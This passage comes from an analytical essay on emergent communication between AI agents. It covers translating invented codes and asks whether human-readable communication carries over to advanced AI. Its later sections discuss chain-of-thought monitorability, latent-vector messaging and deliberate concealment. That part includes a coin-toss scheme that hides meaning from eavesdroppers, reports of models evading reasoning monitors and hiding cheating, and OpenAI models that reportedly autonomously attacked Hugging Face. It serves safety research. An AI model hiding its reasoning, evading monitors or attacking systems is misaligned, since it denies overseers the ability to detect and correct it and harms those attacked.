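The layout of the signals helps explain how agents coped with new objects. In an informative code, the signal for an unseen sheep was close to the signals for dogs and horses, so someone who knew those two could at least guess that the message was about an animal. In a much less informative code, agents used many different signals most often for shirts, so a translator would have learned little from any of them.

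No human used these translations. The simulated speaker repeated names that people had given the photographs, and it couldn't rephrase a name that the listener misunderstood. The test also covered only translation from English into the agents' language, so it doesn't show whether a person could understand the agents' messages.

### Tests with people

Tucker and colleagues' 2021 experiments did involve people, but they used an earlier method without VQ-VIB's complexity penalty. The agents played a naming game with photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. They earned 0.75 of the full reward if they confused two kinds of animal or two kinds of vehicle, but nothing if they confused an animal with a vehicle.

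In one experiment, people looked at a plot of eight of an agent's ten signals, each labeled in English. The researchers then added a ninth point without a label and asked which of two photographs it referred to. A dictionary could not have helped, because it had no entry for the new signal. People chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the points came from English word vectors instead, they were right 66% of the time, which was not significantly different.

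This is evidence that people can interpret an invented signal from its position, but one photograph always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so people only had to see which group the point was closer to. The reward had encouraged the agents to form those two groups. The result doesn't show that people could tell the signal for a cat from the signal for a dog.

Another experiment tested whether agents could understand people. The researchers set the agents' signals to the vectors of English labels and used 100 pairs of images and signals to teach the agents what the signals meant. People then wrote descriptions of photographs, and a language model turned these into vectors for the listener. The listener chose the right one of two images 70% of the time for kinds of object it had trained on, but only 56% for kinds it had never seen. One-hot agents can't take this test because they have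 no way to receive a new phrase. The result shows that a few examples can help agents handle new descriptions, but the experiment didn't test translation of an invented code, because these agents started with signals taken from English.

### Translation without paired examples

A translator may not need paired examples if its texts and the agents deal with the same things. *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (2018) applied this idea to human languages. Two agents, each trained in a different language, learned to translate by playing a game about images, without any text available in both languages. Downey, Zhou and colleagues used similar games in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (2023) to improve machine translation for languages with little written text.

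*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) applied translation without pairs to an invented code. The speaker described photographs of everyday scenes in messages of six symbols, drawn from a set of 64, and the listener had to pick the right photograph out of ten. The researchers then took a language model trained on English and trained it further on the agents' messages and on English captions of the photographs, without telling it which message went with which caption.

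The translations usually captured the main objects but missed some finer detail. Levy and colleagues scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages ranged from 6.1 to 9.2, depending on how the researchers chose the other nine photographs, compared with 0.07 for random messages. Each translation was scored against only the closest of the photograph's five captions, which raises the scores. A fluent but generic caption can also overlap with many others by chance. A stricter test would compare each translation with the captions of a different photograph to show how much of the overlap depends on the message.

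Levy and colleagues also compared how well the method translated different codes' messages for the same sets of photographs. The scores for one code did not correlate with those for another, even when the agents differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers conclude that each training run produces its own code. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, a translator would have to start again with every new pair of agents.

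## What carries over to advanced AI systems

Translators would have less to do if machines reliably developed human-like codes. In Facebook AI's *AI names colors much as humans do* (2021), Chaabouni and colleagues called their results exciting for building AI that communicates with people, because networks trained to cooperate had developed codes that share core properties of human language. Extending these results from 330 color chips to advanced AI systems requires at least six premises, and the experiments support some of them much better than others.

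### The premises

1. Messages are discrete. Chaabouni and colleagues' codes became more complex, and eventually less efficient, as messages during training became more continuous. The premise fails if machines can send each other fine gradations cheaply and reliably.
2. Something keeps codes simple. In the experiments, this was the discrete channel, an explicit penalty on complexity or the need to teach new learners. None of these has to apply to a system with a large memory and a task that rewards fine distinctions.
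3. People and machines share a world and perceive it in similar ways. Nearly all the color agents received CIELAB coordinates, and Baronchelli and colleagues' simulated agents did not reliably reproduce human patterns when they had an arbitrary sensitivity to hue. Sensors or data with no human counterpart would break the premise.
4. Machines need to distinguish the same things as people. De Vries and colleagues' network developed human-like color categories when it learned to recognize objects, but not when it learned to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. An unfamiliar goal could therefore break this premise even if the input is human.
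5. New learners or partners keep arriving. Carlsson and colleagues' chains of learners developed human-like systems. The support from new partners is weaker, since Zhang and colleagues' extra listeners made word meanings more compact but took them further from English. Two permanent partners that train only with each other don't meet the premise.
6. Nobody benefits from hiding the meaning. The games assume this and don't test it, because both agents gain from success and no one else is listening. The premise fails if a system does better when an observer misunderstands it.

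Support for each premise separately may not be enough. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) found no work that had explicitly tried to re-create human language as a whole, and warned that studying one cause at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, passing a language imperfectly from one generation to the next can be enough to make learners build messages from reusable parts. Researchers who keep the same agents together throughout an experiment may therefore attribute this structure to the wrong cause.

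### Three present forms of machine communication

The task and the training largely determine whether needs are similar and whether anyone benefits from concealment. The other four premises depend more on the form of the messages.

| Premise | Text between agents | Written reasoning | Continuous vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete messages | Yes | Yes, but the steps between words are continuous | No |
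| Pressure toward simplicity | Cost of extra text | Cost of extra text | Cost of storing and sending numbers |
| Shared world and perceptual space | Partly, through human writing | Partly, through human writing | Only as far as the models' internal spaces match |
| New learners or partners | Possible | No, the model reads its own text | Limited, because the models must be compatible |

According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), language models that work together in deployed systems coordinate entirely in natural language. This is the easiest form for people to read because the agents start with our words. But Zhang and colleagues' agents also started with English, and their words drifted once they were rewarded only for success. Agents that talk to many partners, including people, have much more reason to stay understandable than copies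 of a single model that train together in a closed group.

#### Written reasoning

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, text that they read back before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that overseers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but that this opportunity may be fragile. Reinforcement learning can shape the text much as REINFORCE shaped the color codes, by making chains of thought that lead to rewarded answers more likely. The same network writes and reads the text, so it never has to adapt to a new partner, and if only the answer is rewarded, the words don't have to keep their English meanings.

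OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' inability to control their reasoning when instructed to as reassuring, because it makes their reasoning harder to disguise. In one task, a model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its chain of thought was 10,000 characters long, and reinforcement learning reduced this kind of control more than tenfold.

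The later evidence is less encouraging. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and that stronger base models and some changes in architecture let models do more without writing anything down. They call their measures imperfect proxies but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. The March and November findings on reinforcement learning point in opposite directions. They could both be right if the effect depends on the details of the training, but then nobody can assume that reinforcement learning will leave reasoning readable.

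Training that rewards or penalizes a model's reasoning can also do harm. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document on a small training run of this kind, in which a model showed more signs of cheating but mentioned it less in its reasoning.

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for the mutual information between its reasoning and its output, a reward similar to Tucker and colleagues' informativeness term. This improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it. But the method would reward a private code as much as a clear English sentence if both determined the output equally well. It may therefore work best on reasoning that is still mostly in ordinary language.

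Readable reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about test answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the same report cites later work showing that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. *TRACE* (2026) cites evidence that models can reach the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupt the reasoning, which suggests that some of the reasoning is written after the model has settled on an answer. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* maintains that chains of thought contain thinking that helps models reach their answers. A resemblance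 score like gNID can't show whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones, because a model can use words exactly as English speakers do and still give the wrong reasons.

#### Continuous vectors

Some computation never becomes text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, reported that part of GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, a network that passes its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. Kahn cites studies in which looped networks matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that sparser written reasoning makes it harder to understand what a model is trying to do.

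Models can also send such numbers to each other. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one agent passes another its last *hidden states*, lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Other methods pass the *KV cache*, the numbers that a model stores about earlier text to avoid processing it again. Some cache entries correspond to pieces of text, but according to *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026), entries from unwritten reasoning exist only as continuous vectors, with no corresponding words to read.

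Researchers developing these methods want to remove the kind of limit that kept the color codes simple. *KVMARK* (2026) credits cache passing with eliminating the "information bottleneck inherent in text-based communication" and cites consistent gains in accuracy on mathematics, common sense and coding. By a rough calculation, a token chosen from 100,000 options can carry at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can carry up to 65,536 bits.

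Speed is another incentive. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) report that in early experiments their method was 8.5 times faster than text when the two models had different contexts. Some researchers compress the messages. For example, *KVMARK* cites a method that keeps only 10–20% of the positions in a cache, which makes messages shorter but doesn't turn them into words.

Continuous messages can be translatable. The positions of Tucker and colleagues' VQ-VIB signals closely reflected the layout of color space. In *Draft-KV* (2026), the models use messages for a task only after training has made it possible to reconstruct text from them. The researchers also ask whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which message it gets. That matters because a listener can ignore informative messages, as one did in Kharitonov and colleagues' number game.

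### Do capable models converge on the same representations?

There is some reason to hope that advanced AI systems will develop word categories like ours. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient categories are a general property of discrete communication. If so, a machine can develop them without a human body or upbringing. Their larger speaker agents also produced simpler codes, so greater capacity doesn't necessarily make a code more complicated. Modern language models also learn from human text, which helped the best of them name colors much as English speakers do.

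The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, would extend this hope beyond words. It holds that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. If that is true, translators could reuse much of what they learn about one model when they study the next. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including convergence with the human brain, "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

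Researchers usually test the hypothesis by giving two models matching inputs, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. Each model turns each input into a vector. Researchers can't compare the two models' vectors directly, so they use some measures to check whether the same items are close neighbors in both models, and others, such as *centered kernel alignment*, to compare the overall pattern of similarities.

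In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. One reason is that researchers may compare many pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the larger models have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to measure what scores would arise by chance and corrected for them. Most of the apparent global convergence then disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart they were.

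That correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the global convergence can disappear because of how the correction treats the maximum over layers, and they consider the question open.

Two agents could agree on which hues are neighbors and still have good reason to put their word boundaries in different places. On the ring of four hues, each hue has the same two neighbors whether or not the hues are evenly spaced, but uneven spacing makes one way of pairing neighbors more informative than the other.

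According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as the same representation. If any linear map between two spaces is allowed, a small sample can make almost any two spaces seem equivalent. With 100 dimensions and 100 independent examples, a linear map can fit the examples exactly even if the spaces have nothing in common. A map counts as evidence only if it also works on new examples, as Tucker and colleagues' map between English and agents' signals did when they tested it on new targets. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar representations may reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared reality, and suggests analyzing how models use them in tasks.

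Work on cache passing offers a practical test. Copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), but different models generally need a learned translator. Rossi and colleagues report that a 13 MB version of their translator could be more accurate than an earlier 956 MB one when both models had the same context. That such a small translator can work suggests that the models' internal spaces have much in common. But the models have usually learned from the same source, human text, and translating a message between them doesn't make its meaning clear to a person.

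### Foreign concepts and deliberate concealment

Even if all capable models represented the world alike, their words could still divide it differently. An agent that manages thousands of computers might need separate words for hundreds of failure patterns that no engineer has named. An engineer could learn some of these words from a paraphrase, but if a pattern depends on 50 measurements at once, an accurate description may be too long to use. Color games don't test this, because people have words for everything the agents see.

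Efficiency doesn't guarantee that a code is simple enough for people, either. Chaabouni and colleagues report that all the human and network color systems they studied correspond to values of β between 1 and 1.14. For a machine that can easily store and use a million words, a much higher β could be appropriate. Its code could lie on the frontier and still have far more words than a person could learn. Discrete channels kept the networks' color codes simple without any penalty for complexity, which is a reason for hope. But those networks were small and had only 330 colors to name, so the result may not hold for much larger systems and vocabularies.

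Agents could conceal what they mean even if their concepts were familiar and their code simple. Suppose two agents on the ring of four hues secretly share the result of a coin toss before each message. After heads, word A covers red and yellow, and word B covers green and blue. After tails, they swap the words. The listener gets 0.19 bits of accuracy, as much as if the words never changed. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the result hears each word equally often for every hue and so learns nothing about the hue. For the eavesdropper, the code's complexity and accuracy are both 0, as they would be for a code with one word for everything.

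Agents in a cooperative game have no reason to develop such a code. Advanced systems might have one if their training rewards behavior that overseers would stop. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model can evade monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. This does not show that the model conceals its reasoning in ordinary use.

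A system may not need a secret code to mislead its overseers. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference, and other studies have found that reading the reasoning can help monitors. Still, the result is a reason not to trust text just because it is readable.

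Readable reasoning has already helped in a real investigation. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Researchers could study concealment in a color game by adding a third network that overhears the messages and guesses the target. If the speaker and listener lost reward whenever this eavesdropper guessed correctly, training would favor messages it couldn't interpret. Researchers could then check whether the code stayed human-like and how much of its meaning a translator could recover without the agents' cooperation.
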